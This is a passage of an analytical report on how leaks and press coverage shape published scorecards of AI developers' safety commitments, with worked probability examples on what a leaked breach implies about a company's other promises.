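The number of leaks from a developer depends on how many promises it breaks and how likely each breach is to leak. Suppose one developer breaks four promises, each with a 50% chance of leaking, while another breaks 20, each with a 5% chance. On average, outsiders will see two leaks from the first and one from the second. Ranking developers by leaks would make the second look more compliant, although it broke five times as many promises.

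Real developers differ in ways that could produce such a result. OpenAI had a public fight over its leadership and a lawsuit that exposed many of its files. Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting a memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The ruling may discourage other former Meta staff from speaking publicly.

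The index grades nine developers from A to F. It found no public record of leaks of internal information from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, whose overall grades were F, D- and F. Anthropic had the highest grade, although it had exposed almost 3,000 files two months before the index stopped collecting evidence. Like leaks, the grades don't measure compliance, so they can't prove that the three companies without known leaks broke more promises. They do show that a company can have no known leaks and still publish very little evidence of safety work.

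Developers are easier to compare on promises that outsiders can check without a leak, such as publishing risk reports on time.

### How scorecards use leaks and press reports

Published scorecards handle leaks in very different ways. Wang and colleagues, as already noted, excluded them from their study of the White House commitments.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what a company has promised, so a company could break every commitment in its framework and keep the same score. Stelling and colleagues also found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments,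 which makes violations less likely to be detected even when documents leak.

The Future of Life Institute uses press reports. For its 2026 index, it collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven experts graded the companies. It credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. But it says that it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights, and that it must assume their official reports are truthful.

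Press evidence can lower a company's grade only for the kinds of breach that reach the press. A company that issues harsh exit agreements is therefore much more likely to lose marks than one that protects its weights badly. Even experts who grade the evidence carefully can pass this coverage bias on to their grades.

One of the institute's 37 indicators, on reporting culture, covers leaks directly. Its description of best practice includes few public leaks, because the company deals with problems internally. That is a reasonable hope, but a company whose staff are afraid to talk would also have few leaks. The indicator partly allows for this by also covering retaliation and gagging agreements. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no recorded leaks, retaliation or disputes over such agreements, but the experts still gave all three an F for governance and accountability.

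Under the same indicator, graders must give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, to reward companies that reform. This works badly for slow leaks. The exact wording of Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo took at least 28 months to become public. If graders date evidence by the event, the message would have lost half its weight before the public could read it.

A leak can help a company's later grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits OpenAI as the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and notes that OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Rewarding the reform is reasonable, but a developer whose equally harsh terms never leaked would have faced no such pressure to publish, and graders would not have known about the terms.

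Scorecards could reduce the problem by separating "no evidence of a breach" from "evidence of compliance" and stating how likely a breach in each area is to become public. A blank entry for weight security would then look like a gap in knowledge instead of a clean record.

### From one broken promise to the others

Leaked breaches are a poor sample of all breaches. Suppose a developer breaks 100 promises that are easy to observe, with *d* at 0.86, and 100 that are hard to observe, with *d* at 0.03. The public would see about 86 breaches of the first kind and 3 of the second. Someone who took the leaks as typical would wrongly conclude that the developer had a problem with exit agreements and chatbot rules but almost none with security.

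There is also a good case for the opposite inference, that a company caught breaking a promise people can see has probably broken the ones they can't. The same executives are often responsible for both promises and face the same commercial pressure. A company willing to break a promise when it might be caught also has less to fear from breaking one in secret. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this view. It finds that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding does not depend on leaks, but a leaked breach could support the same conclusion.

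Invented figures show how strong the inference could be. Suppose half of all developers are careless and break 60% of their promises, while the other half are careful and break 10%. Suppose also that breaches at both kinds of developer are equally likely to leak. Before any leak, the chance that a given developer broke a particular hidden promise is 35%. If a breach of a different promise leaks, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 50% to 86%, and the chance that it also broke the hidden promise rises to 53%. If developers really differ in this way, a leaked breach substantially raises the chance that the developer broke other promises.

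The result depends heavily on the assumption that all breaches are equally likely to leak. A careless developer may also be the one that frightens its staff into silence. If its breaches have a 15% chance of leaking and a careful developer's have a 90% chance, both kinds produce the same number of leaks. A leak then doesn't help show which kind of developer it came from, so the estimate stays at 35%.

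The inference also assumes that carelessness runs through the whole company. But a legal department writes exit agreements and a security team protects weights, and one can be much better than the other. The published grades give the assumption some support, since Anthropic leads in five of the index's six areas and DeepSeek gets a D- or an F in all of them. But those grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and companies that are open about one promise are not always open about another. In Wang and colleagues' study, Meta scored at least 60% overall but zero on weight security, perhaps partly because it gave many of its models away.

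A leak showing that a company broke a commitment through deception is better evidence about whether its statements can be trusted than about its security. This is because OpenAI, for example, chose the terms of its exit agreements, but no company chooses to have a flaw in its access controls. If executives have misled people once, outsiders should give less weight to their next assurance that nobody took any model weights, without concluding that somebody did.

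How far to generalise from a leak depends on who was responsible for what it exposed. The exit papers were a reason to trust OpenAI's statements about its former staff less. They were also a reason to trust Altman's assurances on other subjects somewhat less, since his account of the papers was in doubt. But they were little reason to think that OpenAI guarded GPT-4 badly. Evidence for that came four months later, in William Saunders's Senate testimony.
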